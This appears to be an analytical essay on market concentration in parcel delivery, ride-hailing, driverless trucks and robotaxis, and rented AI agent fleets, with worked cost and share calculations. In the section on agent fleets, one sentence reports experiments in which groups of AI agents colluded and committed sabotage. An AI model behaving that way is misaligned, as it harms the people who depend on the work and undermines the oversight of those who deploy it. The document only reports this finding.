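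Amazon passed the Postal Service in 2025 to become the largest carrier by volume. The lead may be narrow. ShipMatrix, a research firm, estimates 6.7 billion parcels for Amazon and 6.6 billion for the Postal Service, according to Supply Chain Dive. Measured by revenue, UPS and FedEx are each about twice Amazon's size as a carrier. Both have become less interested in low-priced home deliveries, so part of Amazon's lead comes from business they were willing to lose.

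The market also seems to have become less concentrated in the year that Amazon took the lead. Pitney Bowes' volumes imply that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index fell from about 2,450 to about 2,250. UPS and the Postal Service lost parcels, while the small carriers' volume rose by 127%, largely because of the Chinese online retailers Shein and Temu. Some of these carriers keep to dense routes in big cities, which fits the Denver example. It is unclear how fast the small carriers grew. Pitney Bowes' figures imply that their revenue more than doubled, but ShipMatrix put the increase at 15.4%, according to FreightWaves' *Amazon overtakes US Postal Service as largest parcel carrier*.

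### The customer that became a carrier

A typical new parcel carrier starts with nearly empty vans and loses money on every stop until it has enough customers. Amazon could skip most of that stage. Transport Geography's *Mail Carried by USPS and Parcels Carried by Major Carriers* explains that online retailers could enter the business because they generated enough cargo of their own. Amazon had once been the biggest customer of UPS and FedEx. When it moved a neighbourhood's orders into its own vans, its stops were close together from the start, while its former carrier's stops were left further apart. In 2026 Amazon opened its logistics network to other businesses, so it can now add their parcels to the same routes.

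Amazon's robots probably explain less of its share of deliveries than its vans do, although the robots get more attention. The company had over a million robots in October 2026, according to Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026). Most move goods around warehouses. Their basic design came from Kiva, which Amazon bought in 2012. A low robot slides under a set of shelves, lifts it and carries it to a worker, who picks out the item. Only a few thousand of the robots are arms that can pick things up, although Amazon expected to more than double that number during 2026.

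Picking items is much harder for robots than carrying them. Amazon built an arm called Vulcan to reach the highest and lowest shelves. In early 2025, Vulcan failed to find a workable plan for 19.4% of requests, and it succeeded in 90.9% of the picks it attempted. These figures suggest that it completed about 73% of the requested picks. The rest went to a person, and some of the shelves had to make another trip. Amazon announced Blue Jay, a system that coordinated several arms, in October 2025 but had stopped using it by the following February, according to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025). When Amazon deployed its millionth robot in 2025, it still had about 1.2 million people in its warehouses.

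The robots' software does give Amazon an advantage of scale. GeekWire's *Amazon’s robot workforce hits 1 million* describes DeepFleet, an AI system that directs the robots' movements and makes their travel 10% more efficient. Amazon pays once to develop the system and can use it in every warehouse that has the robots. Amazon also owns, supplies and deploys the robots itself, so it doesn't have to bargain with another company over an update or a new task.

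### Drivers attract riders, and riders attract drivers

Ride-hailing has a density effect too. If 25 free cars are waiting at random points in a city of 100 square miles, the nearest one is on average about a mile away in a straight line, or four minutes at 15 miles an hour. With 100 cars the wait is two minutes, and with 400 it is one. Shorter waits attract riders, and more riders mean less idle time for drivers, so more drivers join. This is a network effect between two groups, in which each gains when the other grows.

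The economists Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole published an influential theory of such two-sided platforms in 2003. A platform has to decide how to split its charges between the two sides, as well as how much to charge in total. If a rider pays $20 and the driver receives $15, the app keeps $5. If the app instead charges the rider $21 and pays the driver $16, it still keeps $5 a ride, but the number of rides may change. It could rise in a city short of drivers, because the extra dollar attracts more drivers and shortens the wait.

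In a simple version of the Rochet–Tirole model, the platform's profit is

(pᵣ + p_d − c) × R(pᵣ) × D(p_d)

where pᵣ and p_d are the charges to riders and drivers for each ride, c is the platform's cost per ride, and R and D measure how many riders and drivers will take part at those charges. R and D multiply because a ride needs one of each. At the most profitable prices, another cent on either side would drive away the same percentage of users. If it drove away 1% of riders but only 0.5% of drivers, the platform could move a cent of the charge from riders to drivers and gain rides without giving up any of its margin. One side's charge can even be negative, as when an app pays drivers more than riders pay for the trip.

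### Why a lead may not last

A market tips when one platform's lead keeps attracting more users until its rivals have too few to survive. This requires network effects that remain strong as the platform grows, and it is more likely when leaving a platform is hard and most users join only one. Ride-hailing only partly meets these conditions. Cutting a wait from eight minutes to four will win customers, but cutting it from two to one may not. Riders can also install a second app in about a minute, and drivers can keep two apps open at once.

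Economists call the use of several platforms multi-homing. Suppose a city has 100 drivers, of whom 70 work only for a large app and 30 only for a small one. By the square-root rule, waits on the small app are about 53% longer than on the large one. If half of each group starts working for the other app too, the large app has 85 drivers and the small one has 65, and the small app's waits are 14% longer. If every driver uses both, the large app has no advantage in waiting times.

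*Algorithmic collusion in a two-sided market* (2024) notes that many riders and drivers are not tied to one app. *Dynamics of the Ride-Sourcing Market* (2023) argues that this makes it extremely hard to gain and keep market share. Newcomers still need enough drivers and riders to get started, because most riders won't accept a long wait for a car.

Research reviewed in *Competitive ride-sourcing market with a third-party integrator* (2020) found that competition between apps doesn't always lower fares, because it can split drivers and riders into separate groups and make matching worse. Multi-homing, or using more than one app, reduces this problem but may not make drivers better off. In one model, a single driver can earn more by working for two apps, but nobody gains if all drivers do it.

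### One city at a time

Ride-hailing drivers serve only nearby riders, so a new company can put all its drivers in one city and offer waits as short as those of a much larger company. Chen and Geroliminis (2026), in *Strategic Dispatching Equilibrium under Competition in Multi-Regional Ride-Hailing Markets*, modeled two companies competing in two regions. The smaller company tended to put its fleet in one region and served both only once its share of all the cars passed a threshold. In their example, two companies of similar size served more riders in total than one large and one small company.

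Uber's history fits this account. It operated in dozens of countries when it sold its Chinese business to a local rival, Didi, in 2016. It sold its south-east Asian business to another rival, Grab, in 2018. Having more drivers in America did not shorten waits in Beijing or Jakarta. Uber's American business could help to pay for discounts in those cities, but its rivals could also fund discounts with money from their investors.

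Shipping also has room for specialists, although they need more money to start. Wan Hai, a Taiwanese line with 1.7% of the world's capacity, is the only line just below the top ten that has steadily gained share since 2010. In 2014, the International Transport Forum counted it among the niche carriers that made better profits than most of the industry.

### A test for agent markets

The four histories suggest that anyone predicting that a few firms will win a market for AI agents should name the advantage that would grow and consider what might stop it from growing.

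| Question | What would weaken the advantage |
|---|---|
| Does the cheapest equipment come only in large units that must be kept busy? | Firms can rent or share it |
| Does each job cost less when other jobs are nearby? | A rival can concentrate on one area |
| Does the firm bring a large volume of its own work? | Other large customers can do the same |
| Does each group of users gain when the other group grows? | Users join several platforms, or the gain fades with size |

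Truckload trucking has remained largely fragmented. McKinsey's *The US truckload industry seeks a road to the future* reports that the top six carriers' market share rose by only six percentage points between 2002 and 2015, to 20%. It points to cheap entry, the help of brokers and how easily customers can switch carriers as reasons.

McKinsey nevertheless expected digital tools to favour large carriers. Its example is a carrier that fitted tracking and monitoring equipment to some 8,000 vehicles for $2.5 million, paid $1.5 million a year for data, and saved almost $60 million a year on fuel. But that is only about $310 per truck to install and $190 a year for data, for a saving of about $7,500 a year. As with trip recorders, large carriers probably have little advantage over small ones in buying this equipment.

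The answer to most of these questions would also be no for an insurer that uses agents to settle claims. The agents don't have to travel between claims, and a small insurer can rent computing power by the minute. If large insurers still gained an advantage, the likelier reasons would be better data or the cost of testing and supervising the agents. The agents' supplier, by contrast, needs a great deal of business to cover the fixed cost of training a model, as a shipping company does to cover the cost of a very large ship.

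Automation can also change whether a market ends up with few winners. A human driver can work for two apps, but a driverless taxi takes jobs only from the platforms its deployer chooses, so replacing drivers could remove one of the things that keep one platform from dominating ride-hailing. For riders, an AI agent could compare every app in the city before each trip, if the apps give it access.

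## Who owns and directs driverless trucks and taxis?

Trucks with nobody in the cab now haul paid freight in Texas, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several American and Chinese cities. Companies divide ownership and control in three main ways. The supplier of the driving software may own and run the vehicles itself. A carrier may buy the trucks and pay the supplier to drive them. Or a shipper, a company with its own goods to move, may run the trucks without a carrier.

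### The supplier runs the fleet

Aurora Innovation, a Pittsburgh company that develops driving software for trucks, currently owns most of the trucks it drives for customers. A carrier hands over a loaded trailer and Aurora hauls it. According to Aurora's *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), it holds the federal registration for these trucks and insures them. In July 2026 it had about 25 trucks operating and expected to have 200 by the end of the year, all already promised to customers.

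In this arrangement Aurora is both supplier and deployer, and the carrier is its customer. The carrier decides what to send and when it is due, while Aurora decides which roads its software may use, sends the updates, monitors the trucks remotely and can stop any of them. Aurora also chooses where to expand. Adding Oklahoma City took a few weeks. Aurora hoped to operate in light snow by the end of 2026, and until it does, carriers need human drivers for loads on snowy roads.

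Aurora aims to charge more than $2 a mile for this service, according to 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a Chinese financial news item. The company expects 200 trucks to bring in about $80 million a year, or $400,000 each. At $2 a mile, each truck would have to cover 200,000 miles a year, or nearly 550 a day. That is a lot for one human driver, who needs sleep and days off, but a driverless truck could do it if it seldom breaks down and always has a load.

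Aurora doesn't want to stay in this business. It earns a lower margin when it owns the trucks, and it plans to start moving customers to their own trucks in 2027. Chris Urmson, its chief executive, says he would rather help carriers build their businesses than compete with them.

### The carrier owns the trucks

Hirschbach Motor Lines, a refrigerated carrier with more than 3,000 trucks, is expected to be the first big buyer. In April 2026, Aurora announced that Hirschbach planned to buy 500 trucks with Aurora's driving system, with deliveries starting in 2027 (Aurora, 2026). Hirschbach would own the trucks and pay a subscription for the driving. The driverless trucks would take the long hauls, and Hirschbach's human drivers would take shorter trips that get them home each day.

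The plan covers 500 million driverless miles, or a million miles per truck, which is the distance Aurora designs its current hardware to last. 中财网 reports that Aurora aims to charge more than 85 cents a mile for the driving alone. At that price, 500 million miles would bring Aurora at least $425 million, which is consistent with its own estimate of "hundreds of millions of dollars".

But the April document was a non-binding memorandum. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Lines Up Fleets for Driverless Trucking* (2026) reports that in October the Californian carrier DTL Transport signed a binding contract with Aurora's rival, Kodiak AI, to put Kodiak's system in 75 trucks. DTL will own and operate the trucks and pay by the mile. The first routes will run from Dallas to El Paso and Atlanta, though the companies gave no delivery schedule. Kodiak called it the first publicly announced definitive agreement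 of its kind with an interstate carrier. If that is right, Aurora and Hirschbach had not announced a final contract six months after their memorandum.

A carrier that owns its trucks becomes the deployer and dispatches them, but the supplier still controls the trucks' software updates and which roads they can use. Aurora counts remote assistance as part of the cost of providing its driving system, so its staff would presumably keep helping Hirschbach's trucks when the system can't handle a situation. Aurora and Hirschbach would split the insurance, with Aurora covering the driving system.

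Owning the trucks could also make it harder for a carrier to leave its supplier. Charger Logistics signed up for Aurora's trucks on the route between Dallas and Laredo. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that Kodiak has begun hauling freight between the Dallas and Laredo terminals of Charger USA, apparently part of the same group. As long as the suppliers own the trucks, Charger can compare them on the same road and send its next trailer with whichever it prefers. A carrier that has bought 500 trucks fitted with one supplier's sensors has the right to dispatch them, but it can't switch between suppliers in this way, so it loses some of its bargaining power over the price of the driving.

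Such a carrier could still go back to human drivers, if it could find them, since Aurora's trucks are ordinary tractors.

### The shipper runs its own trucks

Kodiak's largest driverless operation is off the highway, in the Permian Basin, an oil region in Texas and New Mexico. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reports that 35 trucks were running there with nobody in the cab at the end of June. Kodiak's main customer there is Atlas Energy Solutions, which produces the sand that oil companies pump into wells. Atlas owns trucks with Kodiak's system and uses them to deliver its sand.

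Other shippers prefer to hire the service. Kodiak plans to start driverless highway service before the end of 2026 by hauling IKEA's freight between the Dallas and Houston areas. The launch depends on Kodiak finishing its safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough for those roads. By its own measure, the case was 99% complete at the end of October, up from 93% two months earlier. (This measures how much of the argument Kodiak considers finished. A truck can't be 99% safe enough to drive itself to Houston.)

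In 2017, FreightWaves' *Most fleets will not survive the driverless truck revolution* suggested that many more shippers would buy trucks if driverless ones cost 70% less to run, because they could then afford to send them home empty. Suppose a carrier charges a shipper $2.20 for each mile it hauls a load, and finds its own freight for the way back. A shipper that runs its own truck and brings it back empty drives two miles for every loaded mile, so it saves money only if the truck costs less than $1.10 a mile. With a 70% saving on $2.20, the truck would cost 66 cents a mile, or $1.32 for each loaded mile.

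Aurora's target price rules that out for now. If the driving costs 85 cents a mile, the shipper has 25 cents left for diesel, tyres, repairs and the truck itself. Even if diesel were $1.75 a gallon, a truck that gets seven miles to the gallon would use up the 25 cents on fuel alone. Return loads therefore still matter, and so do the carriers and brokers who find them. Atlas can do without return loads because a sand truck has nothing to bring back from a well.

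### Who holds which right

The contracts are mostly private, so the table below is partly an inference from what the companies have said about ownership, insurance and costs.

| Decision | Supplier runs the fleet | Carrier owns the trucks | Shipper owns the trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load, destination and departure time | Supplier, to fill the customer's order | Carrier | Shipper |
| Roads and weather the software accepts | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier |
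| Software updates | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier |
| Remote watching and assistance | Supplier | Mostly the supplier | Mostly the supplier |
| Stopping the trucks | Supplier | Carrier can hold back its own; supplier can stop the driving for every customer | Shipper can hold back its own; supplier can stop the driving for every customer |

The last two columns are nearly the same. What the supplier can do hardly changes with whether a carrier or a shipper buys the trucks, although the difference matters a great deal to the carrier.

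### Truck makers and regulators

A supplier also depends on the truck's manufacturer. Aurora began commercial driverless trips in May 2025 with trucks made by Paccar, the parent of Kenworth and Peterbilt. *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (Transport Topics, 2026) reports that a couple of weeks later Paccar asked for an observer to return to the cab. Aurora complied, as *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (Transport Topics, 2025) also reports, although Paccar neither dispatched the trucks nor wrote their software.

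Aurora solved the problem by buying tractors from another manufacturer, International, and paying an engineering company, Roush, to fit its equipment. It took about a year to get trucks back on the road without observers. Aurora had good reason to avoid a quarrel with Paccar, because it still wants Paccar to install Aurora's system on the assembly line one day. In July 2026 Paccar's chief executive repeated that the company did not yet plan to remove drivers.

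Roush now also determines how fast Aurora can grow before the truck makers take over production. Aurora expected Roush to reach a production rate of about 20 trucks a week, or 1,000 a year, in October 2026, while FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) gave the end of the year as the target.

Volvo, the Swedish truck maker, has gone further than Paccar and sells transport itself. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported in October that Volvo and its partners had launched service in Texas. Volvo builds the trucks and deals with the customers, who include the freight company DSV, and Aurora supplies the driving. The trucks still carry a person, but Volvo plans to begin driverless trips early in 2027 and hopes to have more than 300 driverless trucks by the end of that year. Aurora treats Volvo as one more customer that runs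 its own fleet, but it also needs trucks that Volvo makes.

Regulators decide which states the trucks can enter. Until April 2026, California banned tests of autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that the state then gave its first permits for heavy trucks to Aurora and Kodiak. The trucks must have a safety driver behind the wheel and mostly keep off roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less. When Urmson told investors in July that California now permitted driverless trucks, the state had only opened a process that begins with a driver on board.

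The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, asked a court on 5 August to repeal the new rules. The union argues that the state's motor vehicle department did not properly study the economic effects or weigh the danger to other road users. Kodiak's chief executive called the rules "a major unlock for freight innovation" (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*).

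The permits went to the suppliers, so carriers that want to try the technology in California have to go through one of them. For example, DTL hauled produce between Fresno and Los Angeles in a September pilot with Kodiak's system. If the court struck down the rules, such pilots would have to stop, no matter who owned the trucks. In conventional trucking, by contrast, when one carrier lost its permit, its competitors had more freight to haul.

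### Robotaxis

In the taxi business, the company that supplies the driving software has usually kept ownership of the cars. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, develops the software and runs the largest American fleet. It reported having about 2,500 cars in November 2025, a hundred times as many vehicles as Aurora had on the road in July 2026. Most of Waymo's cars were in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix, where riders can book them in Waymo's own app.

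In Austin and Atlanta, riders book Waymo's cars through Uber. Uber sells the ride and handles cleaning, charging and repairs, while Waymo drives the car and provides remote assistance. This splits control much as a carrier's contract with Aurora does, except that Waymo also supplies the cars.

Dealing with Waymo instead of individual drivers also changes Uber's bargaining position. When Uber cut drivers' pay, some left and others stayed, but Waymo can move all its cars in a city to another app with one decision, as far as its contract allows. Uber has responded by working with many suppliers. In 2025 it made agreements with the Chinese companies Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide to offer their cars outside China and the United States. It also arranged to deploy at least 20,000 Lucid vehicles with Nuro's driving software over six years. Uber or its partners will own these vehicles. Lyft made agreements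 with Baidu for Europe and with Waymo for Nashville.

Platforms and suppliers can both multi-home (work with several partners at once), as human drivers do, but a supplier with its own app has the better fallback. Waymo can carry passengers without Uber, while Uber depends on suppliers for driverless cars.

Tesla controls more of the chain. It builds the cars, writes the software and sells the rides through its own app. Its service opened in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat. Tesla also wants private owners to lend their cars to the network when they don't need them. If 100,000 households did so, ownership would be very widely spread, and each household could take its car back. But while the cars were working, one company would choose the passengers, set the fares and update the software, so the cars would count as one fleet under the definition used for trucks.

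Zoox, which Amazon owns, opened a public taxi service in Las Vegas in September 2025. It builds its taxis without a steering wheel, so a human driver can't take over, whereas a carrier with an Aurora truck can put a driver back in the cab.

These companies do not all compete with each other. Baidu reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, roughly the number Waymo had reported that spring, but Baidu ran most of its cars in China, where they can't serve a passenger in Phoenix. Market shares have to be measured city by city, as with ordinary ride-hailing.

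### What the forecasters expected

In its 2017 forecast, FreightWaves argued that trucking had stayed fragmented because drivers were so hard to hire and keep. Large carriers had cheaper equipment, denser networks and better rates, yet the ten largest truckload carriers had only about 12% of the for-hire market. If trucks no longer needed drivers, FreightWaves expected technology companies, truck makers, brokers or large shippers to displace most carriers.

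Nine years later, three of those four groups have begun to run trucks. Aurora is a technology company with its own fleet, Volvo is a truck maker that sells transport, and Atlas is a shipper that hauls its own sand. But they run very few trucks, and Aurora is trying to hand its trucks over to carriers. Suppliers have so far found carriers useful, though FreightWaves thought automation would make them unnecessary. Carriers have customers, depots and mechanics, and can pay for trucks that a loss-making software company would rather not buy.

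The forecast's starting point is also somewhat doubtful. McKinsey, which expected digital tools to favour large carriers, estimated that the top six carriers had 20% of the truckload market in 2015. The top six can't have a larger share than the top ten, so the two figures were measuring different things. Any later claim that trucking has become concentrated would have to use the same definition at both dates.

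Jain and Rajput (2026), in *Aurora Innovation poised for sharp revenue takeoff through 2030*, collected analysts' forecasts for Aurora, which on average predicted 15 trucks at the end of 2025 and 12,248 by 2030. Aurora had 10 in December 2025 and then temporarily ran fewer to prepare its new model, according to its *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026). If it reaches 200 by the end of 2026, it will have to nearly triple its fleet every year for four years to meet the 2030 forecast.

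All these forecasters have something to sell. FreightWaves sells news and data to the freight industry, and McKinsey sells advice to companies that worry about falling behind. Banks that publish forecasts can also earn fees when a company issues shares. Aurora raised $215 million by selling shares in the second quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $2 million and its operating loss was $266 million. Urmson told analysts that long-haul carriers that don't use Aurora's product within five years won't be competitive. He may be right, but he has a commercial interest in saying so whether or not it's true.

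### Carriers or suppliers?

There is no sign yet that driverless trucks are making the carrier market more concentrated. The first buyers are not the largest carriers. Transport Topics ranks Hirschbach 58th among North American for-hire carriers, and the company's planned 500 driverless trucks would be about a sixth of its fleet. A plan like that could help a medium-sized carrier catch up with a larger one.

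The smallest carriers have more to worry about. Paying by the mile removes much of the fixed cost that would otherwise keep them out, but suppliers have little reason to spend weeks setting up a customer with one truck when larger customers are waiting. Nine in ten American carriers own fewer trucks than DTL alone has ordered. While driverless trucks are scarce, suppliers also decide who gets them first, and a carrier that waits three years might lose customers for good. The market could plausibly become more concentrated this way, though nobody has yet shown that this is happening.

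Concentration among suppliers is already high. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) describes the industry of the early 2020s as "a graveyard of failed startups and R&D projects." The cost of development explains why so few suppliers are left. In one quarter, Aurora spent $164 million on research and development, or 82 times its revenue, not counting shares given to staff. A newcomer would need to fund similar spending for years before it earned much revenue.

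Driverless truck fleets are still so small that each company's share is a poor guide to who will win. In the summer of 2026, Kodiak had 35 trucks running with an empty cab, and Aurora had what Urmson called "a handful" of its new ones. If a handful is five, Kodiak had seven-eighths of the two companies' total. Kodiak's share drops to 58% if the count includes Aurora's older trucks, which Aurora also calls driverless although they carried observers. If a few months of work at one Roush factory brings Aurora to 200 trucks by the end of the year and Kodiak adds none, Aurora will have 85%.

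The mileage is also small. By the end of June, Aurora had driven nearly 440,000 miles that it counts as driverless. Hirschbach's 500 trucks would cover that distance in less than two days at the pace Aurora expects of its trucks. Even if the analysts' forecast of 12,248 trucks by 2030 is right, there will be only about one driverless truck for every 47 interstate carriers.

For the next few years, prices may be a better guide to market power than market shares. Aurora expects its second-generation hardware to cost less than half as much as the first, and its third to be cheaper again. If Kodiak, Aurora and any newcomers have to compete for carriers, some of that saving should lower the price per mile. If the price stays above 85 cents a mile while costs fall, and carriers that own the trucks still pay it, the suppliers will have market power, however many carriers remain in business.

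## Does renting AI agents spread their power or gather it?

A firm can rent 500 software agents within hours and cancel the next day, while a carrier that wants 500 driverless trucks has to wait for a manufacturer to build them. Renting removes much of the fixed cost that favoured large firms when factories adopted robots, so it ought to help small firms catch up. But a firm that rents its agents depends on the supplier for all of them, and richer rivals can still rent far more.

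*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways in which people can be unequal in their use of AI agents: availability, quality and quantity. Availability is whether someone can use an agent at all, which depends on the law, the price and whether they know how to use it. Quality covers how well an agent reasons, how fast and reliable it is, which tools it can use, and its disposition. A pushy agent, for example, may be good at haggling but bad at customer service. Quantity is the number of agents someone can run.

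Renting mainly makes agents more widely available. A dentist can use the same public model as a bank, but the bank can pay for a faster version, connect it to databases the dentist can't access, and run a thousand copies. Sharp and colleagues expect most people to get basic agents while the most valuable uses stay unequal. How unequal depends partly on how much an extra agent adds to a fleet that is already large.

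### What the thousandth agent adds

Suppose an agent solves a certain kind of problem one time in ten, and a test can tell a right answer from a wrong one. If n agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.1)ⁿ

Ten agents succeed 65% of the time, and a hundred almost always do. Adding agents helps much less when a single agent already succeeds 90% of the time. This fits research that Sharp and colleagues cite, in which adding agents improved results on complex tasks and helped most on the harder ones.

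But copies of one agent tend to fail in the same way. Suppose a shared blind spot makes every copy fail on half of the problems, and each copy solves one in five of the rest. A single agent still solves one problem in ten overall, but adding copies soon stops helping.

| Agents | Chance of success if failures are independent | Chance of success with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
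| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 50% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 50% |

With the blind spot, a firm with 1,000 agents does only slightly better than a firm with ten. Sharp and colleagues cite evidence that returns can fall steeply when agents are very similar, and that a varied group of modest agents can beat a single stronger one. A small firm might therefore do better with ten agents on several models than with a hundred copies of one.

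The formula also assumes that checking answers takes no work. That is nearly true in formal mathematics, where a program checks every step. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents had written in 11 days. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents on an early version of a newer model then reproduced the proof. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a time of 30 hours, apparently for the same run. If "dozens" means 50, twenty times as many agents took about a ninth of the time and used more than twice as many agent-hours. The comparison is rough because the second team had a better model and the proof already existed.

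The larger team was faster, but the smaller one also got its proof. Speed matters a great deal to a firm racing a rival to a patent, but much less to one tidying up its accounts.

Most work has no such checker, and a thousand answers are of little use to a person who has to read them all. Large groups of agents can also work badly together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments in which groups of agents failed to coordinate, colluded and committed sabotage. Agents work together efficiently when one can use another as a tool, giving it a defined task and getting back a defined result, but they have trouble working as lasting peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. For now, that probably favours a fleet under one deployer over an alliance of small firms that pool their agents.

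### What a fleet costs

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, sells an AI coding assistant called Copilot. In 2026 it used Copilot to rewrite the software that runs Copilot's own agents, producing more than 800,000 lines in a new programming language, Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) puts the AI bill at about $120,000. One engineer led most of the work, with a team in support, and estimated that it would once have taken a team a year or two. GitHub's own account, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026), describes a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before agents.

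The bill works out at about 15 cents a line, and very little of that paid for writing the final version. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens that Fable 5.2 reads and $40 per million that it writes. If a line of code is about ten tokens long, writing out the finished program once would cost about $320. GitHub may have used other models at other prices, but nearly all of its bill must have gone on reading the old code, testing the new code and trying again.

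The $120,000 also leaves out the people. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, takes a sceptical look at headlines that credited the whole job to one engineer and $120,000 in tokens. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 batches of changes, with automated tests and human review. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, the lead engineer's time alone adds some $70,000. The batches averaged more than 6,000 lines each, which is a lot for a colleague to review. A company without good tests would have to write those first. (GitHub also sells the product that did the work, so it had a good reason to publish the story.)

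Many medium-sized companies could afford such a project even at three times the price, but they may not be the ones that need it. The other companies that Engineer's Codex lists as rewriting large parts of their software include Shopify, X and Discord, all well established. Cheap rewrites reduce one of the few advantages a start-up has had over an incumbent, which is that it has no old code to replace.

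### More solo founders, but not at the top

If renting agents helps small organisations, the smallest should show it first. Kim, Kang and Song (2026), in *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, studied 160,143 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new digital products and users vote on them. They compared launches by one person with launches by teams, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022:

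log(Nₘₜ) = β(afterₜ × soloₘ) + γₘ + δₜ + εₘₜ

Nₘₜ is the number of launches in month t by group m, either solo founders or teams. γₘ, δₜ and εₘₜ mean the same as in the factory robot equation, but for groups and months instead of industries and years. β measures how much more solo launches grew than team launches. Estimating β separately for each year gives 0.621 for 2025, so solo launches had grown about 86% more than team launches since 2022. Solo founders gained the most ground in categories where teams had been the norm, such as financial software.

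Teams' share of the daily top ten, however, rose from 50% to 53%, while their share of all launches fell by two percentage points. (The fall looks small compared with the 86% partly because it is an average over the whole period since the release, while the 86% covers only 2025.) The gains in the top ten went mainly to teams of more than three people. The total number of launches had almost doubled by 2025, but each day still has only ten top places, so a solo founder's chance of getting one has probably at least halved.

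Few solo founders stayed with their products. After ChatGPT's release, 97% of solo launches had no update within a year, only slightly more than the 95.1% before it.

Kim, Kang and Song think that teams combine knowledge and experience that AI can't easily replace. Another possible explanation is that the ranking depends on votes and comments, and five founders can ask more friends to vote than one can. Those friends' votes may matter more than they used to, because twice as many products are competing for attention. The data also end in July 2025, so most of these founders were using chatbots and coding assistants, and few can have had a fleet of agents. One person who directs 50 agents might match a team of five, but could fall behind again if each member of the team also directs 50.

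### A simulated market for agents' work

Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, built an artificial freelance market to see what happens when the freelancers are AI agents. In each round, a platform posts jobs, and each agent either bids for some of them or sits out the round to improve a skill. The platform matches agents to jobs by price and reputation, with some randomness added. Good work then raises an agent's reputation, which helps it win the next job. In the standard version, the score of a bid is proportional to

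q^0.6 × x^−0.4

where q is the agent's reputation for that kind of job, from 0 to 1, and x is its price as a fraction of the client's budget. If an established agent has a reputation of 0.9 and asks for 80% of the budget, a newcomer with a reputation of 0.6 has to ask for about 44% to get the same score. Reputation fades, though. In the main simulation, a result counts only about a fifth as much after ten more jobs, so an agent has to keep earning its lead.

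A human freelancer with a good reputation eventually has to turn clients away, which leaves work for other freelancers, but an AI agent can copy itself and accept every job. Chiu and colleagues found that when agents could do many jobs at once, those with the best reputations took a disproportionate share of the work. If all the jobs were of one kind, a single agent could dominate the market.

A greater variety of jobs reduced this effect. In a market of 100 agents, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.70 with one type of job to 0.24 with 64 types. (The coefficient is 0 when everyone gets the same amount and close to 1 when one agent gets everything.) The platform kept a separate reputation for each skill, so more agents had something they could be best at. These figures don't show how much inequality each extra simultaneous job adds. The agents also chose their actions at random, so this tested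 the market's rules rather than anyone's strategy.

In another experiment, eight language models and two simple fixed strategies competed for 16 jobs a round. The most successful model had 15% of the market. The ten shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 1,160, compared with 1,000 if all ten had been equal. However, no agent could take more than three jobs a round, or about 19% of those on offer, and this limit may largely explain why the market wasn't more concentrated.

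GPT-OSS-120B, a model anyone can download, won that experiment, narrowly beating the more advanced GPT-5 by asking for much less money. In a further test, every language-model agent ran on GPT-5, and an agent instructed to consider its own abilities, its rivals and its long-term plans gained about one and a half times the market share of an agent with standard instructions. A small firm could copy the better instructions for free once somebody had published them.

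Chiu and colleagues present the market as a testbed, not a forecast. It leaves out collusion, disputes, and the cost of computing, so an agent can take on a hundred jobs without paying a supplier for the tokens. Its agents also have no owners. If one firm owned 40 of the 100 agents, or one supplier's model ran 60 of them, measuring inequality among agents would understate how concentrated control is, just as counting carriers can overlook the company that writes the driving software they share.

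### A way out through open weights

A deployer has more bargaining power if it can run a model without the supplier's permission. Some developers make this possible by publishing their model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) used benchmark scores to estimate how far these models trailed the best closed ones available to the public. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

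An open-weight model can limit prices even for firms that never use it. Suppose a rented fleet saves a firm $10 million a year and costs $4 million, for a net gain of $6 million. An open-weight model would save $9 million and cost $3 million to run, for the same net gain. If switching costs $1 million, the supplier can add at most $1 million to one year's bill before the firm would do better to leave. If the open-weight model were much less capable and saved only $5 million, the supplier could add up to $5 million.

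The firm still needs computers and engineers to run the model, and Sharp and colleagues note that this gives better-resourced organisations an advantage. The firm could instead pay a cloud company to run the model. It would then still depend on a supplier, but one with much less power over it, because another cloud company can run exactly the same model.

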